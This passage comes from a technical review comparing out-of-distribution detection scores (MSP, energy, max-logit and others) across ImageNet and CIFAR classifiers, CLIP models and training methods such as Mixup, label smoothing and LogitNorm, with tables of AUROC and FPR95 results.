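Most of these benchmarks use broad collections of everyday images. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) tests a more specialised classifier, a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs of apple leaves into healthy leaves and four diseases. The OOD images show cars, textures and flowers. The paper computes MSP and energy from the same trained network but doesn't include max-logit.

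| OOD set | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 48.2% | 51.6% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Textures | 77.5% | 77.7% | 94.2% | 95.6% |
| Flowers | 41.5% | 40.4% | 100.0% | 99.6% |

The table doesn't support Shah's description of energy as a "meaningful improvement" over MSP. Energy's AUROC is 3.4 points higher than MSP's on cars, where it is still barely better than guessing, and 1.1 points lower on flowers.

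MSP's results also contain two oddities. Its AUROC on flowers is 0.58 in the text but 0.415 in the table. Reversing the order of the scores would turn 0.415 into 0.585, so a sign error in one of the two calculations could plausibly explain the difference. The other oddity is its FPR95s of 100%, which might come from rounding. If more than 5% of the OOD images have an MSP that rounds to exactly 1, a detector that must catch 95% of the OOD images has to flag every image, including all the familiar ones.

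### Other networks trained on ImageNet

*TriScore* computes all three scores as baselines for its own method on four networks trained on ImageNet. The networks are the ResNet-50, the more modern convolutional network RegNet, and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. The ordinary OOD results below are the mean of the near-OOD and far-OOD AUROCs. The attacks make small changes to ImageNet photographs to try to make the classifier err, and their results are averaged over ten ways of computing those changes.

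| Network | Images to detect | MSP | Energy | Max-logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary OOD | 80.63% | 82.68% | 83.02% |
| RegNet | Ordinary OOD | 87.13% | 92.09% | 91.86% |
| ViT-B/16 | Ordinary OOD | 79.78% | 70.70% | 75.92% |
| Swin-T | Ordinary OOD | 81.53% | 77.27% | 80.23% |
| ResNet-50 | Attacks | 59.64% | 54.60% | 54.79% |
| RegNet | Attacks | 61.40% | 70.29% | 69.28% |
| ViT-B/16 | Attacks | 58.43% | 59.57% | 59.32% |
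| Swin-T | Attacks | 59.99% | 59.40% | 59.69% |

With RegNet, energy and max-logit do much better than MSP even on near-OOD images. Averaged over the two near-OOD sets, MSP scores 82.6%, energy 88.5% and max-logit 88.2%. The near-ties in the OpenOOD table therefore don't hold for all convolutional networks, even with the same ID data and OOD sets.

The attacks also affect the networks differently. MSP is 5 points better than energy at detecting the altered photographs with ResNet-50 but 9 points worse with RegNet.

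On ordinary OOD images, energy is above MSP with the ResNet-50 but below it with both transformers. With ViT-B/16, energy is 9.1 points below MSP and 5.2 below max-logit, so energy and max-logit are no longer interchangeable.

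## Comparisons across architectures

In the *TriScore* results, energy beat MSP on both convolutional networks and lost to it on both transformers. Four networks are too few to establish a pattern, and tests on more networks suggest that this one doesn't hold.

Shijo and colleagues computed the three scores on three convolutional networks (ResNet-50d, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNetV2) and three transformers (a ViT, a Swin and Eva). All six models classify images into the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes. They averaged the results over six OOD sets: iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O, two sets of scenes, and ImageNet-O, a set of difficult photographs.

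| Network | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, max-logit | AUROC, energy | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, max-logit | FPR95, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 75.70% | 74.76% | 73.90% | 77.82% | 80.26% | 86.06% |
| MobileNetV3 | 77.64% | 83.17% | 83.61% | 74.95% | 66.39% | 64.33% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 81.87% | 79.06% | 75.96% | 56.76% | 55.93% | 63.70% |
| ViT | 85.85% | 83.21% | 81.38% | 45.21% | 39.92% | 40.86% |
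| Swin | 83.68% | 83.56% | 82.18% | 54.19% | 47.94% | 48.67% |
| Eva | 87.98% | 87.58% | 86.92% | 40.88% | 36.63% | 34.78% |
| Average | 82.12% | 81.89% | 80.66% | 58.30% | 54.51% | 56.40% |

MSP has the highest AUROC on every network except MobileNetV3, but it has the lowest FPR95 only on ResNet-50d. On the ViT, switching from MSP to energy lowers the AUROC by 4.5 points and improves the FPR95 by 4.4 points. On average, energy is 1.9 points better than MSP by FPR95 and 1.5 points worse by AUROC.

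MSP had the best average AUROC even though the OOD sets included ImageNet-O, which its creators designed to make MSP fail on a ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues warn that this design biases comparisons.

### Whether high logits for other classes are a good sign

Shijo and colleagues explain the differences between networks by how each score treats the logits below the largest one. Write *r* for the log-sum-exp of all the logits except the largest, *m*. The three scores then depend only on *m* and *r*:

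- MSP is 1 / [1 + exp(*r* − *m*)], so it ranks inputs by *m* − *r*.
- The max-logit score is *m*.
- The energy score is log[exp(*m*) + exp(*r*)], which rises with both.

High logits for the other classes therefore count against an input under MSP, count for it under energy and make no difference under max-logit. Input B, with logits (4, 4, 4, 4), has an *r* of 5.10, while input C, with (5, 0, 0, 0), has an *r* of 1.10, which is why B ranks above C under energy but below it under MSP.

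*r* affects the energy score and MSP with opposite signs, but not with equal weight. A small increase in *r* raises the energy score by 1 − MSP times that increase. Energy therefore barely depends on the other logits for an image with an MSP of 0.99, but depends mostly on them for an image with an MSP of 0.1. MSP always ranks images by the full difference between the max logit and *r*.

Shijo and colleagues conclude from FPR95 that ResNet-50d needs the negative sign, MobileNetV3 the positive sign, and Swin only the largest logit. By itself, this just restates which score did best on each network. But they also sorted each image's logits by size and compared ID and OOD images at each rank, using iNaturalist as the OOD set. In both ResNet-50d and Eva, the second-largest logits of the two groups overlapped heavily, while the 190th and 900th separated the groups about as well as the largest did.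 The 350th separated them in ResNet-50d but not in Eva.

This conflicts with Liang and colleagues' finding that the lowest-ranked logits overlap heavily between ID and OOD inputs. The two groups used different networks, so both could be right. If so, no fixed rule for the lower logits, including the rules built into MSP and energy, will suit every network.

### Choosing the signs for each network

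Shijo and colleagues' own score, ATLI (Adaptive Top-k Logits Integration), sets the signs separately for each network. It needs no real OOD images:

1. Sort every image's logits from largest to smallest, and standardise the logit at each rank using its mean and standard deviation over the training images.
2. Create artificial OOD samples. Half are equal blends of two training images from different classes. The other half are unlikely points drawn from a single bell-shaped distribution fitted to the network's features for all training images.
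3. For each rank below the first, measure how well the logit at that rank separates training images from artificial samples. Keep the best 10% of ranks, or 100 of them on ImageNet.
4. Give a rank a plus sign if its logit is on average at least as high for training images as for artificial samples, and a minus sign otherwise.
5. Add the average of the signed logits at the chosen ranks to the standardised largest logit.

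If every sign is negative, this is close to Liang and colleagues' LogitGap, which subtracts the average of the other logits from the largest.

Across the six networks, ATLI averaged an AUROC of 86.86% and an FPR95 of 47.78%, which are 5.0 and 6.7 points better than max-logit. The gain was smallest on MobileNetV3, where energy uses the same sign as ATLI. ATLI's AUROC on that network was 0.5 points higher than energy's, but its FPR95 was 1.1 points worse.

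The researchers also tested the signs alone, using all 999 other logits. ResNet-50d did better when every sign was negative and MobileNetV3 when every sign was positive, and signs chosen with the artificial samples improved the results on all networks. This test is better evidence for their account than the comparison of MSP with energy, because it changes only the signs.

The method's performance depends heavily on which artificial samples are used to choose the signs. The average AUROC was 86.36% with blended images alone. With the unlikely feature points alone, the average was 77.18%, well below plain max-logit, and the result on ResNet-50d was 51.43%, about the same as guessing. If the artificial samples are a poor imitation of unfamiliar data, a score that doesn't require choosing signs may work better.

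The ranks less clearly need to differ between networks. Using ranks 10 to 80 for all six gave nearly the same AUROC (86.75%) and a somewhat worse FPR95 (50.20%). However, the researchers picked that range after seeing which ranks separated real OOD images, so it had an unfair advantage.

### Eleven more networks

*Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) studies how tuning a detector on OOD data inflates its results. As baselines, Lee and Kang computed MSP, max-logit and energy on 11 public ImageNet networks, with OpenOOD's five test sets. None of the three scores has a constant to tune, so this inflation doesn't affect the comparison. The AUROCs below are averages over the five sets, and "21K" marks networks pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K.

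| Network | MSP | Max-logit | Energy | Energy minus MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-L | 80.36% | 83.18% | 82.86% | +2.50 |
| ResNet-50, V1 weights | 81.14% | 83.91% | 83.62% | +2.48 |
| ResNet-18 | 78.37% | 80.82% | 80.56% | +2.19 |
| ViT-B/16, SWAG weights | 86.07% | 88.16% | 87.95% | +1.88 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B, 21K | 89.43% | 90.29% | 90.38% | +0.95 |
| SwinV2-B, 21K | 87.47% | 88.23% | 87.11% | −0.36 |
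| DeiT3-B/16, 21K | 81.54% | 78.55% | 75.49% | −6.05 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.60% | 77.00% | 71.95% | −8.65 |
| Swin-B | 79.33% | 72.05% | 64.05% | −15.28 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 80.34% | 73.73% | 57.40% | −22.94 |
| ResNet-50, V2 weights | 77.50% | 73.23% | 52.52% | −24.98 |

Averaged over all 11 networks, energy has an AUROC of 75.8%, against 80.8% for max-logit and 82.0% for MSP. Energy beats MSP on five networks, by at most 2.5 points, and loses on six, four of them by more than 8 points.

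By FPR95, energy beats MSP on seven of the 11 networks. Switching between AUROC and FPR95 changes which score is better on two networks, SwinV2-B and DeiT3-B/16. On DeiT3-B/16, energy's AUROC is 6 points worse than MSP's, but its FPR95 is better, at 56.16% versus 58.83%.

These FPR95s seem to follow Liu and colleagues' definition, the share of OOD images accepted when 95% of ID images are accepted. The evidence is the results for the ResNet-50 with V1 weights, a model OpenOOD also uses. For MSP on NINCO, Lee and Kang report an AUROC of 79.94% and *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* reports 79.95%, but the FPR95s are 76.35% and 56.88%. The second paper's figures match OpenOOD's, which give the share of ID images wrongly flagged, so Lee and Kang's must be the share of OOD images accepted. Energy's better record on FPR95 therefore fits the earlier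 suggestion that it does relatively well when a system has to accept 95% of ID images.

### Architecture or training?

Public networks usually differ in training as well as architecture, so a difference in results between a ResNet and a Swin could come from either. A difference between two sets of weights for the same architecture at least can't be due to architecture.

The ResNet-50 appears at both ends of the table. According to Lee and Kang, the V1 and V2 weights differ only in the training recipe, yet energy is 2.5 points better than MSP with one and 25.0 points worse with the other. On iNaturalist the contrast is even larger:

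| ResNet-50 weights | MSP | Max-logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 88.41% | 91.16% | 90.63% |
| V2 | 84.82% | 80.39% | 51.19% |

With the V1 weights, energy and log MSP are both good detectors, and their sum, the max-logit score, is better than either. With the V2 weights, energy does little better than guessing. Adding it to log MSP contributes mostly noise, so max-logit performs worse than MSP.

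With the V2 weights, the AUROCs of max-logit and energy on iNaturalist differ by 29 points, which is possible only if −log MSP varies a lot between images. A single class therefore can't be dominating the softmax for nearly every image.

The V2 network's softmax probabilities still contain useful information, as results for the GEN (generalised entropy) score show. GEN uses only these probabilities. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) describes it as the sum of [*p*(1 − *p*)]^γ over the highest probabilities *p*, with γ between 0 and 1. The sum is small when one class has nearly all the probability, so its negative serves as the familiarity score. In Lee and Kang's tests, GEN's average AUROC was 84.30% with the V1 weights and 83.27% with the V2 weights, so it barely changed, whereas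 energy performed far worse with the V2 weights.

GEN beat MSP and energy on all 11 networks, and max-logit on ten. Lee and Kang gave it an advantage by choosing its constant on the test sets. In Shijo and colleagues' tests, though, GEN also beat MSP on all six networks and energy on five. Like MSP, GEN ignores the common level of the logits, so MSP's weakness may come mostly from using only the largest probability. Hendrycks and colleagues' results with probability profiles support the same explanation.

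Lee and Kang's table also lists the ViT-B/16 with two sets of weights. Energy does 8.7 points worse than MSP with the ordinary weights and 1.9 points better with the SWAG weights, which come from pretraining on a huge collection of images labelled with hashtags. *PViT* (2024) reports a larger gain for a ViT with SWAG weights and a linear classifier. The model's average AUROC over six OOD sets was 79.97% for MSP, 87.45% for max-logit and 87.50% for energy. In the same paper, energy's gain over MSP was only 1.8 points on a ResNet-18, a convolutional network.

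*In or Out?* (2023), the paper that introduced NINCO, lists two versions of the ViT-B-384 network, with accuracies of 86.0% and 81.1%. Energy lowers the FPR95 on NINCO from 51.9% to 36.9% in the more accurate version, but only from 69.5% to 68.1% in the other.

### Does pretraining on more images help energy?

The networks pretrained on larger collections are mostly in the upper half of Lee and Kang's table, and the convolutional ConvNeXt and the Swin show the same tendency as the ViT. Energy is 22.9 points worse than MSP on ConvNeXt-B but 1.0 point better on ConvNeXtV2-B with ImageNet-21K pretraining. It is 15.3 points worse on Swin-B and only 0.4 points worse on SwinV2-B. The networks in each pair also differ in architecture, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than the one between the two ViTs. DeiT3-B/16 fits the tendency less well, since energy is 6 points worse than MSP despite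 the pretraining.

There is also a problem with testing such networks on SSB-hard. Zhang and colleagues explain that this OOD set consists of classes from ImageNet-21K, so a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K may have learned to recognise them before its final training. In all three of the 21K networks, energy does best relative to MSP on SSB-hard:

| Network | Energy minus MSP, SSB-hard | Energy minus MSP, average of the other four sets |
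|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-B, 21K | +2.5 | +0.6 |
| SwinV2-B, 21K | +4.5 | −1.6 |
| DeiT3-B/16, 21K | −0.6 | −7.4 |
| ResNet-50, V1 weights | 0.0 | +3.1 |

The ResNet-50, which has no such pretraining, shows the opposite pattern. Earlier exposure to the supposedly unfamiliar classes might explain the difference, but three networks are too few to show this. Without SSB-hard, the evidence that pretraining helps the energy score would be slightly weaker.

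### Feature size in larger networks

Vaze and colleagues suggested that max-logit works because familiar images get larger features than unfamiliar ones. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested 44 ImageNet networks and argue that this difference in size doesn't hold for networks in general. They say the earlier evidence came mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time.

Feature size varied strongly in a SwinV2-B and a DeiT3, both within and between classes, but much less in a ViT trained with the augreg recipe. Logits tend to grow with feature size, so variation in size unrelated to how familiar an input is should add noise to max-logit and energy, and perhaps less to MSP.

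If this noise were the main problem, energy should improve on MSP much more for the augreg ViT than for the other two models. On NINCO, energy lowers the FPR95 by 12 points for what appears to be the same ViT in *In or Out?*, by 10 for SwinV2-B in Lee and Kang's tests and by 6 for DeiT3-B/16. The improvements are in the expected order, but SwinV2-B's is so close to the ViT's that varying feature size can't explain much at this threshold.

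### Are transformers different?

Zhang and colleagues expected transformers to detect OOD inputs better than the ResNet-50 because transformers classify ImageNet more accurately. The ViT-B/16 and Swin-T they tested reach 81.14% and 81.59% accuracy, compared with 76.18% for the ResNet-50. But the transformers showed no clear advantage in OOD detection, and two of the best methods on the ResNet-50 did much worse on them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that researchers designed most post-hoc scores around convolutional networks.

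*Sparsity as a Key* (2026) reports results for a Swin-T on the same OOD sets. Energy's AUROC is lower than MSP's, at 73.35% compared with 76.72% on near-OOD images and 81.47% compared with 86.31% on far-OOD images. The FPR95s differ more, at 75.22% for energy and 49.32% for MSP on far-OOD images.

These results agree with *TriScore*'s, but they don't show that energy works poorly on transformers in general. In Lee and Kang's table, energy's two worst results come from convolutional networks, the ResNet-50 with V2 weights and ConvNeXt-B. Of the 21K or SWAG networks on which energy roughly matches or beats MSP, two are transformers. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a transformer on ImageNet-21K, max-logit improved on MSP by about as much as it did for their convolutional network.

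*ViM* (2022) gives another mixed set of results, this time with a transformer as the exception:

| Network | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, max-logit | AUROC, energy | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, max-logit | FPR95, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepVGG | 78.10% | 77.56% | 76.38% | 70.55% | 73.50% | 78.99% |
| ResNet-50d | 77.99% | 75.39% | 71.08% | 67.96% | 69.34% | 78.39% |
| Swin | 87.57% | 88.40% | 87.77% | 43.44% | 35.28% | 35.08% |
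| DeiT | 79.48% | 76.79% | 72.80% | 66.43% | 64.49% | 70.14% |

Here energy beats MSP only on the Swin, while MSP does better on both convolutional networks. Across all these papers, energy's AUROC minus MSP's on Swin-family networks is +0.2 in *ViM*, −0.4 for SwinV2-B, −1.5 in Shijo and colleagues' tests, −4.3 for Swin-T in *Sparsity as a Key* and −15.3 for Swin-B. The networks differ in size and version, and the papers use different OOD sets, but knowing that a network is a Swin clearly helps little in choosing a score.

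Max-logit ranks more consistently. Shijo and colleagues, Lee and Kang, and *ViM* report 21 sets of average results in total. Energy has a higher AUROC than MSP in seven of them, and max-logit does in eight. Max-logit beats energy in 19, and it never comes last on either AUROC or FPR95. The identity doesn't guarantee this, since max-logit did come last in OpenOOD's near-OOD test on CIFAR-10. The counts also depend on which networks the researchers chose, some of which are closely related. Still, for an ImageNet classifier whose training is unknown, these results favour max-logit over energy. Choosing between max-logit and MSP is harder, because max-logit usually has the better FPR95 and MSP more often has the better AUROC.

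### Smaller image collections

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared many scores on two networks, a convolutional VGG-13 trained from scratch and a large pretrained ViT that they fine-tuned. The ID data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and Tiny ImageNet. They sorted the OOD sets into near, middle and far groups by how similar their CLIP features were to those of the ID images.

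They ranked the scores within each experiment, tested whether the differences in average rank were larger than chance would produce, and reported all the scores they couldn't distinguish from the best. They measured performance with the area under the risk-coverage curve and a modified version of it, so their results aren't directly comparable with AUROCs.

On the VGG-13, energy and max-logit were consistently in the top group for near-OOD images. On more distant images, and with more classes, scores based on feature geometry tended to replace them in that group. On the ViT, the most consistent scores on OOD images were GradNorm, which uses the size of a gradient, and a score that measures how badly a simplified model of the training features reconstructs a new image's features.

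The proposed explanation is based on neural collapse, a pattern that can appear late in training. The features of each class gather tightly around their average, the class averages spread out evenly, and each class's weights in the final layer line up with its average. The VGG-13 trained on CIFAR-10 was close to this state. For nearly every familiar image, the correct class's logit was much larger than the others, so both the largest logit and the log-sum-exp were consistently high. The fine-tuned ViT was further from collapse, and its logits were a less reliable indication of whether an image was familiar.

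This is a plausible reason for energy and max-logit to do well together, since a dominant logit also makes them nearly equal. It doesn't explain why they would beat MSP, which is also high when one logit dominates. The experiment has the same confound as the comparisons of public networks, because the ViT had extensive pretraining and the VGG-13 had none. Neural collapse depends on training as well as architecture, so we can't tell from this result whether a VGG-13 with similar pretraining would behave like the ViT.

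The differences between the three scores can be small on data such as CIFAR-100. Lee and Kang trained a plain ResNet-18 on this dataset, and the AUROC averaged over three training runs and six OOD sets was 79.35% for MSP, 80.26% for max-logit and 80.32% for energy.

### Models that match images with text

CLIP and similar models can classify images without training on a fixed list of classes, which is called zero-shot classification. Someone writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model turns the image and the descriptions into vectors. The logit for a class is the cosine similarity between the image vector and that class's description vector, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

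Cosine similarities can't exceed 1, so the temperature matters far more than it does for an ordinary classifier. Suppose there are 1,000 classes. Image P has a similarity of 0.30 to one class and 0.15 to each of the other 999. Image Q has a similarity of 0.28 to one class and 0.20 to each of the other 999.

| Score | Image P | Image Q |
|---|---|---|
| Largest similarity | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Average similarity | 0.1502 | 0.2001 |
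| MSP, *T* = 1 | 0.00116 | 0.00108 |
| Energy, *T* = 1 | 7.058 | 7.108 |
| MSP, *T* = 0.01 | 0.9997 | 0.749 |
| Energy, *T* = 0.01 | 0.3000 | 0.2829 |

At *T* = 1, no class can dominate the softmax, since even a similarity of 1 to one class and 0 to all the others would give an MSP of only 0.0027. The energy score is almost exactly log 1,000 (6.908) plus the average similarity, so it ranks Q above P even though P matches its best class more closely and more clearly. MSP ranks P first because it orders images roughly by how far the largest similarity is above the average.

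At *T* = 0.01, which is about the temperature in CLIP's softmax, the energy score is close to the largest similarity for both images, and all three scores put P first. Energy and max-logit can still disagree when an image is about equally similar to every class. They can differ by as much as 0.01 · log 1,000, or 0.069, which is a lot on this scale. An image with a similarity of 0.25 to every class would have an energy score of 0.319 and rank above P.

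OOD images had flatter similarities than in-distribution images in Liang and colleagues' CLIP models, which could explain why energy's AUROC was about 2 points below max-logit's in their NINCO test, and perhaps also in Jung and colleagues' far-OOD tests. Energy at *T* = 1 on raw similarities would probably do much worse, because it would rank images by their average similarity, and OOD images had higher similarities than in-distribution images to every class except the best-matching one. Energy's AUROC of 72% in Liang and colleagues' test suggests that they scaled the similarities first, as CLIP does.

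The evidence on MSP and max-logit is less consistent. Max-logit was slightly ahead in Liang and colleagues' NINCO test. *In or Out?* reports a cosine score and maximum concept matching for zero-shot CLIP models on the same OOD set. Maximum concept matching takes a softmax of the similarities, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as equivalent to MSP. The cosine score is the max-logit score if it is the largest similarity to a class description. Maximum concept matching did better on a large CLIP model, with an FPR95 of 67.1% against 72.5% for the cosine score. On a smaller model the two were nearly equal, at 79.8% for maximum concept matching and 79.1% for the cosine score.

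Zhang and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with an ordinary ImageNet classifier that used a ViT of the same size. CLIP was much better on far-OOD images, but results on near-OOD images were mixed. They tested only MSP and max-logit because most detectors don't work with zero-shot CLIP, although energy can be computed from the same logits.

If someone adds a classification layer to CLIP's image network and fine-tunes it on ImageNet, the logits no longer have to lie between −1 and 1, and the model behaves like any other classifier. *In or Out?* includes several networks of this kind. These are the FPR95s on NINCO for three of them, identified by their ImageNet accuracy:

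| Accuracy | MSP | Max-logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87.2% | 50.2% | 47.4% | 50.3% |
| 87.0% | 48.8% | 43.7% | 44.1% |
| 86.6% | 61.9% | 61.6% | 65.8% |

Max-logit performs best on all three networks, beating MSP by 0.3 to 5.1 points. Although the networks are all ViTs of the same size, energy is clearly better than MSP on one, level with it on another and worse on the third.

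## Experiments that change the training

Public weights for the same architecture usually come from training recipes that differ in several ways, so researchers can't tell from them which difference made energy work on one model and fail on another. Retraining is a more direct test. If researchers change only the labels or the loss and keep the same architecture and test images, any change in how the scores rank must come from the new labels or loss, or from chance variation between runs.

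Wang and colleagues retrained the ResNet-18 from their CIFAR-10 comparison, in which energy had led MSP by about 1 point after ordinary training. They tried three alternatives:

- Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels. A picture that is 70% dog and 30% cat gets the label "70% dog, 30% cat".
- ARPL+CS, a method from open-set recognition, learns "reciprocal points" that lie far from the features of the training classes, and uses these points to classify.
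- Outlier Exposure adds images from outside the training classes, here 300,000 varied small pictures, and trains the network to give every class the same probability on them.

These are the average AUROCs over the same six OOD sets, with each network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 (95.45% after ordinary training):

| Training | Accuracy | MSP | Energy | Max-logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 95.81% | 87.82% | 83.48% | 86.57% |
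| ARPL+CS | 91.02% | 93.07% | 95.18% | 95.05% |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.16% | 98.57% | 98.57% | 98.58% |

Mixup made all three scores worse. MSP fell by less than 6 points and energy by about 11, so MSP moved into first place and beat energy on all six OOD sets. Wang and colleagues describe max-logit and energy as stable under Mixup, which is hard to reconcile with energy's fall of about 11 points.

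They found the opposite order in their open-set tests, which hold some classes back from training. With Mixup, MSP averaged 89.11%, energy 90.59% and max-logit 90.65%, all slightly higher than with ordinary training. So Mixup doesn't always harm the energy score. The open-set networks learned different sets of classes and were tested on unfamiliar images closer to the training data, and either difference could have affected the results.

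ARPL+CS roughly doubled energy's lead over MSP, to 2.1 points, although it made the classifier less accurate. On Textures, however, MSP scored higher, with 91.64% against 90.11% for energy. Wang and colleagues largely followed the official code for ARPL+CS and Outlier Exposure, so the training runs may differ in more than the loss. Such differences can affect the results a lot. With another training schedule, ARPL+CS reached a higher accuracy of 92.99%, but energy's AUROC was only 90.20%.

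After Outlier Exposure, the three scores are practically tied, partly because they are all nearly perfect. Each orders about 1.4% of the pairs wrongly, and two scores can order a pair differently only if one of them orders it wrongly, so any two differ on at most 2.9% of the pairs. This can't be the whole explanation, because the scores are also close together on CIFAR-100, where they are far from perfect. There, Outlier Exposure gave 79.60% for MSP, 79.14% for energy and 79.64% for max-logit.

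The agreement did not hold for larger images. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with 15 million photographs as outliers and averaged the results of eight tests of new classes and changed image styles. MSP scored 68.48%, max-logit 74.67% and energy 75.03%, compared with 78.11%, 79.33% and 79.35% without the outliers. They think the outliers were too unlike the test images. In support of this, they found that detection got worse as the distance between the outliers and the test images in the network's features grew.

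### How the training targets move the logits

We can explain part of this with the simplified training step used earlier, which acts directly on the logits. Under cross-entropy, the step changes each logit in proportion to

target probability − current probability

Mixup and Outlier Exposure still use cross-entropy, but with different targets. The gradient for each logit is its predicted probability minus its target probability. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so the gradients sum to zero. Both methods therefore directly change the differences between logits but not their average, although in a real network the weight updates may also shift the average.

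If a four-class network gives an outlier probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, Outlier Exposure sets all four targets to 0.25. A gradient step then changes the largest logit by −0.45 and each of the others by +0.15, times the step size. The energy score changes by the average of these changes weighted by the current probabilities, which is −0.27. Log MSP is the max logit minus the energy score, so it changes by −0.45 + 0.27 = −0.18. All three scores fall, as they do for any starting probabilities that aren't already equal.

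If the average logit stays near zero, the outlier's logits all end up near zero. Its max-logit score is then about 0 and its energy score about log *n* for *n* classes (2.30 for ten), while a confidently classified familiar image may score 10 or more on both. This would explain why the scores agree on unfamiliar images that resemble the outliers. The direction of the training step follows from algebra, but where the logits end up is conjecture, because equal logits give uniform probabilities whatever their value. Wang and colleagues' histograms do show that Outlier Exposure made familiar and unfamiliar images easier to tell apart by their largest activations in the later layers.

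Mixup has a different effect on the gaps between logits. For an equal blend of a cat and a dog, the ideal output gives each class a probability of 0.5, so the two logits are equal and far above the rest. MSP is low for this image, but energy adds 0.69 to its largest logit. If OOD images also tend to get two or more high logits in these networks, MSP will rank them low and energy will rank them higher. On house numbers, energy's AUROC was 8 points below max-logit's, so energy must have raised many OOD images past familiar ones, but nobody has shown that the blended labels caused this.

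Wang and colleagues suggest instead that Mixup lowers the largest logit by dividing confidence between two classes. For this to reduce the AUROC, the largest logits would have to fall further for familiar images than for OOD images, because subtracting the same amount from every image's score leaves the AUROC unchanged. Neither explanation accounts for why Mixup did no harm in the open-set tests.

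ARPL+CS is harder to analyse in this way. Its logits come from the reciprocal points, so their level might be a better indicator of how familiar an image is than in an ordinary classifier. That would fit the result that energy and max-logit improved slightly while MSP did not, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing takes a little of the target probability away from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all classes. With 1,000 classes and a smoothing level α of 0.1, the correct class has a target of 0.9001 and every other class a target of 0.0001. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the correct logit rises further above the others. With these smoothed labels, the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by log(0.9001/0.0001), or about 9.1, and a larger gap increases the loss.

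Every training image that fits its target exactly then has an MSP of 0.9001, and its energy score is 0.105 above its max logit. Max-logit and energy can still rank such images, but only by the constant added to all of an image's logits, which does not affect the loss.

A controlled experiment by Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification and How to Fix It*, clearly shows how smoothing affects errors. Selective classification means withholding the answers most likely to be wrong. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet from scratch, varying only the smoothing strength α between runs. They left out Mixup because it also alters the labels.

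In one test, they combined 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and accepted the 10% of images with the highest MSPs. These are the shares of accepted images that the networks got wrong, calculated from their counts:

| α | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary labels) | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 0.2 | 8.5% | 3.9% |
| 0.3 | 10.0% | 6.0% |

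The damage grew with α on both architectures, although smoothing slightly improved the ResNet-50's accuracy when it classified every image. Most of the ResNet-50's extra errors were on sketches. Xia and colleagues computed the scores in 64-bit arithmetic, so rounding isn't the cause.

They explain the damage by comparing the training step with and without smoothing. Smoothing pushes the predicted class's logit down by an extra amount proportional to

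α · (probability that the prediction is correct − 1/*n*)

With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, label smoothing lowers the predicted class's average target by 0.095 when the prediction has a 95% chance of being correct and by 0.030 when it has a 30% chance. This difference wouldn't matter if a network fitted its smoothed targets perfectly, because smoothing lowers the ideal MSPs without changing their order. It matters when the network fits some images worse than others and is confident about predictions that are likely to be wrong.

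Measurements on new images support this account. Among predictions with the same MSP, the networks trained with smoothing tended to have higher max logits when they were wrong than when they were right. The ResNet-50 with ordinary training had about the same max logits in both cases.

The identity implies that, at a fixed MSP, energy equals the max logit plus a constant, so energy is also higher for the wrong predictions. MSP is unaffected by this misleading difference. Xia and colleagues found that smoothing also badly hurt error detection with energy, and that energy detected errors much less well than MSP with or without smoothing.

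Dividing each image's logits by a measure of their overall size and using the largest result as the score repaired most of the damage from label smoothing without retraining. Among images with the same MSP, this tends to lower the scores of those with higher max logits, which are more often misclassified after label smoothing. It made little difference for the networks trained with ordinary labels.

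Xia and colleagues studied errors on known classes and left the effect of label smoothing on OOD detection to future work. If smoothing also suppresses max logits less on unfamiliar images, so that they stay high, it would harm energy and max-logit more than MSP. They note that ImageNet recipes often combine label smoothing with Mixup, so one or both may explain some of energy's failures on public networks, though the tests of those networks can't confirm this.

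### Logit normalisation during training

Dividing the logits by their size can also be part of training. In *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) observe that cross-entropy keeps enlarging the logits of images that the network already classifies correctly. Their method, LogitNorm, divides each image's logit vector by its length and by a small constant before computing the loss. Doubling all the logits then leaves the loss unchanged, so the network can't reduce the loss just by enlarging them.

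LogitNorm also makes the loss depend on the common level of the logits, which doesn't affect ordinary cross-entropy. Input C, with logits (5, 0, 0, 0), has a length of 5, so dividing by the length leaves its largest logit 1 above the others. Adding 5 to every logit gives (10, 5, 5, 5), which has a length of 13.2. The lead after division is then only 0.38, so the loss is higher if the first class is correct. For any given gaps between logits, the length is smallest when the average logit is zero. LogitNorm should therefore push the average towards zero on correctly classified images.

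Wei and colleagues trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with each loss, repeated the training five times, and averaged over the same six OOD sets as Liu and colleagues:

| Training data | Score | FPR95, cross-entropy | FPR95, LogitNorm | AUROC, cross-entropy | AUROC, LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 49.52% | 15.65% | 91.55% | 96.91% |
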